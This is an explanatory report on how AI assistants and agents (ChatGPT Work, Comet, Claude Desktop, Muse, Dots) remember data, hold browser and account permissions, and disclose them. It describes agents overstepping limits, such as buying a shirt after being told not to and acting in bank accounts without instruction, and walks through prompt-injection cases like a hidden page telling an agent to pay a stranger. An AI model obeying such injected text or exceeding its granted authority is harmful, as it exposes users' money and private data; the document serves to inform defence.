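Saved notes are the oldest form of ChatGPT's memory and the easiest to inspect. ChatGPT sometimes wrote down things the user had told it, and the user could read the list and delete entries. Willison (2025) considered this acceptable in *Building software on top of Large Language Models* because it left him in control.

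On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past chats. The closest thing to an official announcement that Willison could find was a post on X. A help page added a few details, including that only the paid Plus and Pro plans had the new feature and that free accounts still had only saved notes.

Willison noticed the change when he uploaded a photo of his dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because the model already had his location from earlier chats. Researchers who test ChatGPT from a personal account can have the same problem without noticing, as two people may get different results from the same model and prompt.

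The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary and inserted it at the start of every new chat, rather than searching old conversations as Willison had first guessed. Willison then got ChatGPT to print his summary, using a prompt that named its headings and asked for the full text. It described his programming interests, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans. It also recorded his device, the age of his account (237 weeks) and a rating of his recent messages, 30 of which counted as "good interaction quality" and nine as bad. A model can make up such a document, but Willison recognised himself in this one, and Rehberger had described the feature working the same way.

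In 2025, users had no ordinary way to correct a single line of this profile. They could turn off the whole feature, or archive a conversation to stop it from influencing later ones. Willison had to work this out himself because ChatGPT could not give him the answer when he asked.

OpenAI has since given users a memory summary they can read, which is an improvement even though the summary may be incomplete. A user who corrects an error there can't tell whether all the data behind the summary has changed along with the visible text. Opting out of references to past chats is still the more dependable control, but it also loses the useful memories.

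Each Work task starts with the profile and a short list of recent tasks and files. The agent can use the profile but can't edit it, according to Shlok. That should make it harder for a malicious web page to plant a false memory directly, although text from the page could still end up in a later summary.

The search tool, called Personal Context, lets the agent query a separate service when a task needs earlier material. The service searches the user's Chat and Work history and returns relevant excerpts, as Willison had first suspected in 2025. A summary might record that someone has asked about a medical condition, but a search can bring back the exact symptoms. To know everything the tool could find, a user would have to reread their whole chat history. Deleting a conversation should remove it from the search, but Shlok reports no test of this and describes no separate switch for the tool.

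Files make it harder to remove information from Work. An uploaded contract goes into the Library, and the task also keeps a working copy. Shlok found that the two do not synchronise, so a task can keep reading an old version after another task has changed the Library copy. He also found no stated rule on how long the working folders last. Someone who wants the contract gone would have to consider both copies, the conversation about it, any saved note and the profile.

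In 2025, Willison wanted memory that stayed within a project, so that his jokes about pelicans would not affect his work. OpenAI added a project-only option to ChatGPT that August. Anthropic launched Claude's memory the following month. It kept a separate summary for each project, which users could read and edit, and showed the tool calls Claude made when it searched old chats. Google had Gemini learn from past chats by default from August 2025, but users could turn this off. These were the terms at launch, more than a year ago, and they may have changed since.

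Giving users a readable summary of what a product remembers does not make that information safe once the product can also reach the web. Ayush Paul, for example, extracted personal details from Claude's memories.

### Permission prompts and site settings

OpenAI's help page on the cloud browser is good. It explains that the browser has its own cookies and logins and does not use the tabs, passwords or history of the browser on the user's device. It also explains how to clear one site's data, which signs the user out. According to OpenAI, when a site needs a login, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the address before typing anything.

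Users who don't want ChatGPT to ask before each new site can let it approve addresses that seem safe or allow every site, though OpenAI advises against allowing every site. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also describes these options. Whatever the general setting, users can allow or block particular sites. ChatGPT is supposed to ask again before taking consequential actions on an approved site, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. Shlok found that the system also records whether the agent may move files to or from each site, a permission the help page does not mention.

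The desktop app's built-in browser also keeps separate logins, but according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, a Chrome extension can use the person's existing profile, open tabs and signed-in sessions. A user who has read only about the cloud browser could easily underestimate what the extension can access.

The larger gap is that these settings are for browsers. Programs in Work's code environment connect to the internet separately, and OpenAI does not say that blocking a site in the cloud browser also blocks it for code. A user who approves every website by hand might still leave that connection open.

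OpenAI mentions another safeguard, auto-review, in which its most advanced models check important actions involving connected tools before they happen. According to The AI Wire, Willison's biggest unanswered question was how Work defends against prompt injection. He expected it to use Codex's auto-review mechanism but had not seen this confirmed. The launch announcement partly confirms this in a passage on security for organisations, but does not specify which actions count as important or whether personal accounts get the same protection.

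OpenAI publishes more documentation for business customers. Its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) is a guide for security, legal and IT staff, with chapters on compliance, governance and how to observe what agents do. It covers workspace agents, a related product for Enterprise and Edu customers, and dates from ten weeks before Work's release.

OpenAI's public material covers roughly half of the inventory well. It describes the browser, scheduled tasks, website publishing and plugins, and since August it has described lasting logins. OpenAI discloses little or nothing about the open network default, the shared folders and the search of old conversations. These three features matter a great deal to someone worried about a leak, because the folders and conversations hold private data and the open network access could let that data out. OpenAI can be precise about other details. Its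 *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) specify that the model GPT-6.1 Terra is available in Work and Codex but not Chat, and that it does not support one data-location option in the United Arab Emirates.

### Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels

Lockdown Mode is OpenAI's closest equivalent to a public list of the ways data can leave ChatGPT. The company introduced it on 13 February 2026 for organisations with high security needs, such as those whose executives might be targets. It began extending the mode to personal accounts on 4 June, and Willison (2026) noted that free ones were eligible.

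Besides browsing and downloads, the setting limits two features with less obvious risks. ChatGPT stops retrieving images from the web, because an image's address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. Users also can't approve network access for code written in Canvas. OpenAI says the setting doesn't change memory, so the model still has the private information, and the setting protects it by limiting the ways it can be sent out.

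OpenAI advises administrators that reading from a trusted connected app is less risky than writing to it, because reading creates nothing that an attacker could see. Writing is riskiest when the administrator cannot tell who will see the result. A message in a private channel and a comment on a public page may both count as "write access", but only the comment is visible to strangers. Ordinary users would benefit from the same explanation when they connect an account. On personal accounts, OpenAI decides for them and blocks live access and write actions that conflict with the mode's protections.

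The help page does not name ChatGPT Work. It lists "agent mode" as disabled, but that term referred to using ChatGPT's earlier agent, which OpenAI has retired. It also exempts network access in Codex, whose harness Work uses. Readers therefore can't tell whether Lockdown Mode disconnects Work's code environment from the internet. A subscriber could test this by turning the mode on and asking Work to contact a server whose logs they can read, but people who need the mode shouldn't have to do that.

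The mode has also failed at least once. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November that researchers had used HTML pop-ups to get around it and gain access to a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

OpenAI announced its "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode. The labels are for people who want to keep using the features but know the risks. They appear on a few network features in ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since begun to retire. In Codex, the label is beside the switch for internet access, which is a good place for a warning because users read it while deciding whether to turn access on.

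A warning label works less well for a feature that is already on. If Work's code environment can contact any site from the first task, the user may never open the settings screen where a label would appear. OpenAI also plans to remove each label once it decides better security has made the feature safe enough for general use. Without a dated public list of labelled features, an outsider who sees no warning can't tell whether OpenAI removed the label or never added one.

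## Comet and Claude Desktop: access installed on users' computers

OpenAI hosts ChatGPT's code environment and the cloud version of Work, so a fault there mainly exposes what the user has uploaded or connected. Software on the user's computer can expose much more. Outsiders found this kind of local access in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for Mac and Windows. Both companies had published something about the features involved, but neither had made clear that part of the access was in place before the user asked for it.

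### How a browser extension reaches a local program

People often open web pages written by strangers, so browsers normally block those pages from accessing the rest of the computer. A page can't start a program or look through the user's documents. An extension, which is an add-on to the browser, may be able to read and change the pages a user visits, but it can't run programs on the computer by itself.

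Some extensions have a good reason to contact a local program. A password manager's extension, for example, may need to fetch a login from the manager's desktop app. Chrome and other browsers built on Chromium, such as Edge, Brave and Opera, provide an approved way to do this. According to Google's *Native messaging*, the desktop app must save a small registration file for a "host", the local program the extension will contact. The file gives the host's location and lists the extensions that may contact it. When a listed extension tries to connect, Chrome starts the host in a separate process, and the extension and host exchange messages.

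The host runs outside the browser's sandbox with the same access as the user, so it can generally open any file the user can. According to Microsoft's documentation, Edge reads and validates the registration file but does not install or manage it. In practice, the app that sets up the bridge writes its own authorisation, and it can do so without showing the user a prompt.

### Comet's hidden extensions

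Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in AI agent, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent's shopping on its site. On 19 November, the browser security company SquareX reported that Comet contained two extensions that users could not turn off. Neither appeared in the browser's extensions panel, so most users would not have known they existed. One, Comet Agentic, carries out the browser's automated tasks. The other, Comet Analytics, processes browser data and monitors what Comet Agentic does.

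Comet used its own MCP-based interface instead of native messaging, and Comet Agentic could run commands on the user's computer through it. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, only pages on Perplexity's own domain could communicate with the two extensions, so an ordinary malicious website could not call the interface directly. SquareX worried that someone who compromised Perplexity's site or one of the extensions might gain control of Comet users' computers. It had no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface.

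In a press release, *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust* (CyberNewsWire, 2025), SquareX acknowledged that Perplexity had documented what the interface was for, but objected that the documentation did not disclose the built-in extensions' persistent access to the interface.

Perplexity called SquareX's work "fake security research" and the scenario contrived, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. Perplexity objected mainly that the demonstration depended on a person preparing the machine by hand, which the AI agent would not do, and that Comet did ask for consent. Its spokesperson said that users set up local MCP tools themselves and specify the exact command to run, and that any further command needs their confirmation.

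SquareX accepted that its demonstration needed manual steps, but said it had chosen that method to show what the interface could do without breaking into Perplexity. The two companies disagreed about consent. SquareX said that its researchers had installed no local MCP tool and had seen no request for permission. It added that the test had worked on every copy of Comet for Mac and Windows without special configuration. SquareX also told TechRadar that three outside researchers had replicated the attack.

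These accounts may conflict less than the companies' language suggests. Perplexity described what happens when a user adds a local tool in the intended way, while SquareX described what the interface would accept from the built-in extension. Both could be accurate if Comet asked for confirmation only in its own screens and the interface did not enforce it, but this is a guess because neither company has published enough detail to settle it. Still, SquareX's evidence bears more directly on whether a command could run without consent, and Perplexity did not explain why the researchers had seen no prompt.

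SquareX had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Its *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* promotes the company's product before explaining the finding, and describes the product again at the end. Its worst-case scenarios therefore warrant caution, but Perplexity confirmed that the interface existed. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which also sells browser security, was less alarmed, saying in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that the demonstrated attack had to clear "a significant bar".

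By 20 November, Perplexity had disabled the interface in an unannounced update, and SquareX's test now returned "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity acknowledged the change to Help Net Security but attributed it to an "abundance of caution", so the update is not an admission that the report was right. SquareX had first written to Perplexity on 4 November and said it received no answer. Perplexity said it couldn't open the Google document SquareX had linked to, and that SquareX ignored its request for access. Private contact had led to no change in two weeks, but Perplexity disabled the interface within about a day of the report's publication.

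Fixing a problem silently leaves users as uninformed as adding a feature silently. Comet users had no public notice that the interface was off, so they had no reason to expect one if Perplexity turned it back on. Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, hoped the company would not quietly do so.

Perplexity also complained that SquareX knew nothing about Perplexity's internal safeguards and had never audited them. That was presumably true, and it was also true of Comet's users, who relied on Perplexity to keep its own site and staff accounts secure because a failure there could have exposed their computers.

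### What Hanff found in Claude Desktop

Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher, was debugging a native messaging program of his own in April 2026 when he found a registration file from Anthropic in the folder of his Brave browser. He had installed Claude Desktop but never a Claude browser extension. The file authorised three Anthropic extensions to start a helper program inside the Claude app. In That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, Hanff set out what he then found on a second Mac:

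- The app had put identical files in the folders of seven browsers: Chrome, Edge, Brave, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and Chromium.
- Only Chrome and Brave were on the machine. Hanff put the number of missing browsers at four, but his own listing shows five.
- The Chrome file dated from 20 December 2025 and the other six from 19 January 2026. All seven had last changed on 16 April.
- Claude Desktop's own logs recorded 31 completed installations. Hanff concluded that the app rewrote the files each time it started, so a user who deleted one would soon have it back.

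Hanff's evidence that Claude Desktop wrote the files is very strong. The app's log listed each file by browser and location. macOS also attaches a hidden marker to files that shows which program wrote them, and the markers on the two browser files he checked matched the one on Claude Desktop's log.

He had seen no consent screen and found no list of these registrations in the app's settings. If he later installed Edge, the bridge would already be registered there.

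### What others confirmed and disputed

Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) reported that users on Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn had confirmed the findings. Noah Kenney, a security researcher at Digital 520, also validated them in an email to The Register, according to eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026). Nearly all of this evidence concerned Macs, and Malwarebytes did not know whether Claude Desktop behaved the same way on Windows.

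*Claude In Chrome Troubleshooting*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, separately confirms that the Claude app registers its own host for Chrome. The app began doing so when it gained browser automation for Cowork. The guide exists because this host, registered through an undocumented file, could conflict with the one for Claude Code. Even people who wanted Claude in their browser could then see an error saying the extension was not connected, although everything seemed to be running.

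Kenney did not accept the word "spyware", and Malwarebytes thought it unfair. Their objection seems right, because spyware normally means software that secretly collects information about someone, and Hanff did not report that the helper had collected anything. He himself called it a dormant "spyware capability". But Malwarebytes agreed with Hanff that the app had made computers easier to attack and that Anthropic should have told users.

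Hanff also used one of Anthropic's figures misleadingly. In Anthropic's own tests, prompt injection succeeded against its Chrome extension 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them. Hanff cited both figures but then wrote that the feature on users' laptops could be compromised "roughly one time in four", which is the rate without defences. Both figures come from deliberate attacks on a working extension, and Hanff had no extension installed.

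### A dormant bridge and a working one

On Hanff's computer, the helper program wasn't running. It would start only if one of the three authorised extensions was present and called it. The Claude in Chrome extension, which the user has to install, reads pages and clicks buttons, while the bridge connects it to Claude on the computer. Someone with the registration file but no extension has therefore not given Claude access to their bank account, even if the bank's website is open in a tab.

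Once both parts are installed, the access is extensive. Anthropic documents a similar bridge for Claude Code, which lets Claude use any site where the user is signed in, fill in forms, extract data from pages and record what happens in the browser. Hanff took his list of powers from that documentation. Since the two bridges serve the same extension, the desktop app's bridge probably gives Claude similar powers, but Anthropic had not published an equivalent description of it.

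The dormant file still carries some risk because an attacker who took over one of the three extensions could use it to start the helper as soon as the extension reached the browser. Without the file, the attacker would need another way to set up the bridge, since an extension can't normally write its own registration file. Leaving the file out would protect much less against malicious software already running on the Mac. Claude Desktop wrote its files without a prompt, and another program with the same access could presumably do the same.

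### Whether Anthropic replied or changed the app

On 21 April, Hanff sent Anthropic a formal notice, which That Privacy Guy printed in full. He wrote that he used Anthropic's services every day and wanted an update within 72 hours that would remove the files and not write them again until a user installed the extension. Malwarebytes also asked Anthropic for a response and had none when it published on 22 April. On 27 April, eWeek reported that Anthropic had still made no public comment. The app was still writing the files on Hanff's computer that day.

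Antiy, a Chinese security company, described a later change in *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026), published after 12 June. Its response team, Antiy CERT, wrote that Anthropic had added an authorisation switch, which the team elsewhere called a pop-up. The report gives no version number or date for the change, and its English text is a machine translation, so it is hard to tell what the user now sees. Antiy also thought the underlying permissions had stayed much the same.

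Anthropic's desktop release notes for 5 to 23 June do not mention the registration files (Anthropic, 2026). The app had a menu switch for the Chrome extension by 9 June, when the notes list a fix to it, and this may be the switch Antiy meant. But a switch that stops Claude from using the extension would not necessarily stop the app from writing files into browser folders. Anthropic could also have announced a change in April or May, before the period these notes cover.

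In August, Anthropic gave Claude a way to browse without this bridge. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a browser inside the desktop app that requires no extension and has no access to the user's own tabs and logins. Constantin (2026) says in *Claude now has its own browser* that it is on by default. This is much better for tasks that need no existing login, because a mistake or a prompt injection can't reach the sites where the user is signed in through Chrome.

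Anthropic still supports the older route, however. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported in the same week that the extension had become generally available on all paid plans. The desktop app may still write the files that Hanff found. Mac users can check for them by searching for the file name he published, but only if they already know about the problem.

### When a feature is public and its permission is not

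Perplexity had documented an interface for local tools, and Anthropic had publicly offered an extension that let Claude use Chrome, so both companies could argue that they had disclosed the relevant feature. Readers would learn from that material what the product could do on request, but not that Comet's hidden extensions had constant access to the interface, or that Claude Desktop had authorised extensions in browsers where the user had never wanted Claude.

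That is not adequate disclosure. People who decide against a feature tend to assume they have also avoided its risks, as Hanff did when he chose not to install the extension for privacy and security reasons. A standing permission makes that assumption at least partly false. To decide sensibly, users need to know when the permission begins, which software can use it and how to remove it.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Code shows that this is feasible:

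| | Comet's built-in extensions | Claude Desktop | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the product set up the access | With the browser | Without a request from the user | When the user first turned on the Chrome integration |
| What else a command or connection needed | Nothing, according to SquareX; the user's consent, according to Perplexity | An authorised extension | The Claude in Chrome extension |
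| Did the company document the feature? | To a limited extent | Yes, as Claude in Chrome | Yes |
| Did it document the standing permission? | No, according to SquareX | Hanff found no documentation | Yes, with the file's location |
| Could the user remove it? | No, until Perplexity disabled the interface | Only until the app next started, according to Hanff | Not stated |

Anthropic's Claude Code page limits the browser integration to Chrome and Edge and says that Brave and Arc are not yet supported. Hanff called this a contradiction because Claude Desktop had written files for both unsupported browsers. The page covers a different product, so it was not strictly false. Still, a Brave user who read it, Anthropic's most detailed public account of how Claude connects to a browser, would have been misled about whether Anthropic's software wrote files for Brave.

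Both permissions crossed a boundary that people rely on, between the browser and the rest of the computer, and both persisted when the user was not using the feature. Claude Desktop also changed the folders of other companies' products. A disclosure rule limited to permissions of this kind would produce a short list. There is a reasonable case against publishing every internal permission, because a large program has so many that a complete list would bury the few that matter.

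Comet's permission was more serious than Claude Desktop's while it lasted, because the extensions came with the browser and, according to SquareX, could run commands without further setup. It was also harder for an outsider to discover. Hanff found Claude Desktop's with only a few standard commands and some knowledge of where browsers keep their files, and Anthropic's own log supported his finding.

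### Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive

Hanff argues that Claude Desktop's files broke EU law even if nobody ever used the bridge. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known as the source of Europe's cookie banners, covers storing information on a user's device or reading information already there. A company needs the user's informed consent for either, unless it is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The rule long predates the AI Act and applies whether or not the software uses AI.

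Claude Desktop stored registration files, each 411 bytes of text, on Hanff's computer without asking. That Privacy Guy (2026) argues that Article 5(3) covers these files even though they contain no personal data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* in 2019 that the article protects any information on the device. Hanff counted 18 times between 9 March and 27 April when the app wrote the files, and he regards each write as a separate breach.

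The argument depends mainly on the exception for what is strictly necessary. Every desktop app has to store some files to work, and nobody expects a consent screen for each one. If a user asks Claude to work in Chrome, Anthropic has a good case that the Chrome registration is necessary. Its case is much weaker if the user has not installed the extension, and it is hard to see why any service the user requested would need a file for a browser that isn't on the computer. Anthropic has not publicly answered the argument, so its best defence may be one that Hanff did not consider.

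Hanff complained to Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner on 27 April. On 5 May, the Commissioner's office transferred the whole complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area. The Maltese office added that its powers under the ePrivacy rules covered only entities established in Malta.

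The transfer made sense for the part of the complaint under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which lets one national authority take the lead in a cross-border case. The ePrivacy Directive has no such system, so Hanff replied that the Maltese office had to protect people in Malta itself. On 8 May, the office agreed that the lead-authority system did not apply, but said Maltese law gave it no grounds to investigate a company without an establishment in Malta. It said Hanff should take the ePrivacy part directly to the Irish authority.

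Hanff doubts that this will work because, he says, the Irish authority once refused to investigate one of his ePrivacy complaints on the ground that he was not in Ireland. He announced that he would ask the European Commission to act against Malta for failing to implement the directive properly. He previously campaigned over BT's secret trials of the Phorm advertising system, which led the Commission to open proceedings against the United Kingdom in 2009.

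Neither of the Maltese office's replies addressed whether Anthropic had broken the law. The OECD's incident database entry *Anthropic's Claude Desktop Secretly Installs Browser Backdoor on macOS* calls the installation a direct breach of legal obligations, but the text is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. As of 29 November 2026, the index of That Privacy Guy listed no post about a reply from Anthropic or a decision from Ireland or the Commission. It did list several about Google Chrome, which Hanff alleges downloads a 4 GB AI model to people's computers without consent and downloads it again whenever they delete it.

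## Personal agents in bank and shopping accounts

Comet and Claude Desktop changed what software could do on the user's own computer. An agent that signs in to a bank or a shop also involves a company that may not know the agent is there. Concern about this grew after Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). In September, OpenAI also launched Dots for its more expensive plans. It opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

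### What the banks reported

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that major US banks were detecting unapproved AI agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally agreed to this and supplied the login, although most banks forbid it by requiring customers to log in themselves. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Mills said many of the cases involved people simply giving a username or password to an agent the bank had not vetted. Some banks had also traced agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without the user's instructions.

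Nearly all of this comes from Mills's unnamed sources. They said that "some" banks knew of unauthorised access, but did not say which ones. Mills did not say how many accounts were involved, name the agents or describe any customer who had lost money.

The banks' responses are better documented. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the public positions of three of them, and Mills obtained statements from two spokespeople.

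| Bank | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | It will block AI agents from client accounts. Customers should not give their passwords to anyone. | It is trying to contain the risk |
| Bank of America | It is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises | The limits are already in force |
| Citi | Third-party agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. Customers can give certain outside services read-only access. | Nothing further |
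| Morgan Stanley | It has not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms" | It has begun blocking third-party agents |
| Wells Fargo | No statement in Mills's article | It is trying to contain the risk |

Morgan Stanley's denial doesn't necessarily contradict the sources. A bank can block agents as a precaution, and it might not call an agent "rogue" if a customer had authorized it.

The story's weakest claim is that some agents acted on their own, because Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. A transfer that looks strange to the bank may be what the customer asked for, a mistake by the model, or the result of a prompt injection. The bank can't easily tell which, because it sees only the request and not the customer's conversation with the agent.

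Banks also have a commercial reason to keep out even perfectly safe agents, which could move idle money from a current account paying almost nothing to one paying 3% or more. According to 张's *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, a Chinese report that draws partly on the Financial Times, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. 张 puts the cost of paying 3% on that money at about $47 billion a year, nearly half of the banks' combined net profit.

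The banks' security argument may still be right. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and the bank worries that customers will later dispute where an agent sent it. According to 张's report, Federal Reserve officials privately welcomed the restrictions and thought that liability might require legislation. By 28 October, Bank of America was telling customers to stop sharing passwords with agents (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*).

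A financial company's own AI tools can also give attackers a way in. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The tool was Binance's, and the security executive Ori Segal considered it the only new part of the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). Binance does not appear to have published which systems the tool could reach, whether it could move funds itself or whose approval it needed. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether narrower permissions would have stopped the theft.

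### A password compared with a limited permission

An agent with a customer's bank password can generally do whatever the customer can do online, but an official interface can allow much less. Many services use OAuth, a standard for delegating access. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains it. After the customer approves access, the service issues a token, a piece of data that the application sends with its requests, so the application doesn't need the password. The service can attach limits to the token.

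Suppose Maria has $3,000 in a current account and $12,000 in savings, and she asks her agent whether she can afford a $1,500 holiday. If it has her password, it signs in to the bank's website and looks at her balances and recent spending. If the bank offers an official interface, the agent sends her to the bank's own login page instead. She signs in there and agrees to let the agent read the current account for 90 days. The bank then issues a token, and the agent uses it to request her balance and transactions. She gets a useful answer either way, but the agent's other powers are very different:

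| What the agent might do | With Maria's password | With a read-only token for the current account |
|---|---|---|
| See the $3,000 balance | Yes | Yes |
| See the $12,000 in savings | Yes | No |
| Send $1,500 to someone | Yes, unless the bank requires a check it can't pass | No |
| Change her contact details | Yes, unless the bank requires a check it can't pass | No |
| Return next month | Yes, until she changes the password | Yes, until she withdraws permission or the 90 days end |

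While comparing hotels, the agent might read a page with a hidden instruction to pay a "deposit" to a stranger. If the agent has the password, Maria depends on the model to recognise the trick, on the agent's maker to ask her first, or on the bank to find the payment suspicious. The bank would refuse the payment if the agent had only the read-only token, even if the agent tried to make it. The token does less to protect her privacy, because an agent that can read her transactions and reach the web could still send them to the stranger.

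Banks often send a code by text or email as a second check on a login or payment. Akoya (2026) points out that this may not help if the agent can read the messages. Akoya sells banks an alternative to shared passwords, so it has an interest in making them sound dangerous, but the point is plainly right. Someone who gives the same agent a bank password and access to their email has given it both parts of the login.

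Limited permissions have a weakness too, because a token usually covers a type of access rather than a particular task. In an example from Fortune's article, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. If the user authorised purchases weeks earlier, the token is still valid and the shop has no reason to refuse. Only the agent's maker has a record of the instruction not to buy.

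One solution is to limit how much an agent can lose. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the brokerage Robinhood offers agent accounts with separate funds, limits and a kill switch. The customer bears the risk, but only for the money in that account. Maria could put $1,500 into such an account and let the agent book the holiday without risking her savings.

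### What Muse and Dots tell users

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that each person decides how much access Muse gets. Zuckerberg told users, "You choose which apps and services Muse has access to", and said they could disconnect them at any time (The National, 2026). These statements don't specify what Muse may do inside each account. Someone about to connect Gmail needs to know whether Muse will be able to send messages as well as read them.

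Once it has access, Meta's personal agent Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (The Next Web) adds that it can pay with the user's card. Before the launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a report that Muse would also track spending in bank accounts.

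Muse seems to need approval for a plan more than for each step. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse works out how to do a job and goes ahead once the user authorises it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved. How well this works depends on how specific the plan is. Sentinel can enforce the clear limit in "Book a hotel in Lisbon for under $400", but with "sort out my holiday" it has to guess what the user would accept.

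OpenAI is more specific about spending, stating that the user must approve each purchase a Dot makes through ChatGPT Wallet. Its clearest statements about other accounts are in its general help pages on ChatGPT's connected apps and cloud browser. The comparison below assumes that Dots follow the rules on those pages, though they may differ in some details.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Permission scope | The apps and services the user chooses | The accounts the user connects. Approval settings do not reduce the access an app has. |
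| Actions that need approval | The job as a whole, apparently, with Sentinel checking the steps | Every Wallet purchase. For connected apps, the user picks one of four levels. |
| How long access lasts | Apparently until the user disconnects the app | One purchase for a Wallet approval. A connected app stays until the user disconnects it, and a browser login until it expires. |
| How to withdraw it | Disconnect the app | Disconnect the account, or clear the site's data to sign out of the browser |

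On this evidence, OpenAI gives users a better idea of what they are agreeing to, mainly because its four levels distinguish reading from acting. But users also have to know more, for instance that disconnecting an app doesn't sign the browser out of the same service. A single screen showing the four answers for an account before the user connects it would be much easier to use than several help pages.

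Meta also said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", and that the agent uses them from secure storage. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its cloud browser, which keeps logins between tasks. If these claims are true, the arrangements prevent a malicious web page from getting the model to reveal a password. But they don't limit what the agent can do after it signs in, so it could still empty Maria's savings account.

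Outsiders can check only some of this. A user can disconnect an app and then ask Muse to read from it to see whether it still can. Users can't inspect the password store, which is inside the virtual machine that Meta (2026) says holds both the agent and the person's data. Meta also says that nothing users tell Muse reaches its advertising systems, but only Meta can verify that.

### How a website can recognise an agent

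A bank or shop can treat an agent differently from a person only if it can tell them apart. The simplest method is a stable identifier, which can be a label in each web request for the software that sent it, such as the "ChatGPT-User" label that Willison found in his server log. A site can write a rule for that label, but any other program can copy the label, and an agent can avoid the rule by using an ordinary browser's label.

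An agent's maker can also publish the internet addresses its agents use. A site can then check whether a request came from one of those addresses, which are harder to fake than a label. This works for agents that run on the maker's own machines, but not for Comet, whose agent browses from the user's computer over the user's own internet connection.

Cryptographic signatures are the strongest of the three methods. The maker creates a matching pair of keys, one private and one published. It uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the destination and the time, and the site checks the signature with the public key. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a new request, and the signed time makes an old signature hard to reuse. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser this way. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, covers how many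 others identify themselves.

Banks seem to need help distinguishing good agent traffic from bad. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that 52% of banks in a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium couldn't do so, compared with about 40% across industries. Darwinium has a product to sell, but the result fits what bank executives told Mills.

A signature would only partly solve their problem, because it wouldn't show Maria's bank whether she had asked for a transfer. According to Fortune's article, a site may recognise the company behind an agent without knowing which agent it is dealing with. The article proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, and includes limits that other systems can check before each action. In the shirt example, the shop would see "no purchase" in the record and refuse the order.

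Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. It would not expressly require records that connect the agent's maker, the shop and the payment service.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

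Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Part of its complaint was that Perplexity's Comet agent didn't identify itself when it logged in to customers' accounts and shopped there, so Amazon couldn't easily distinguish the agent from a customer using an ordinary browser.

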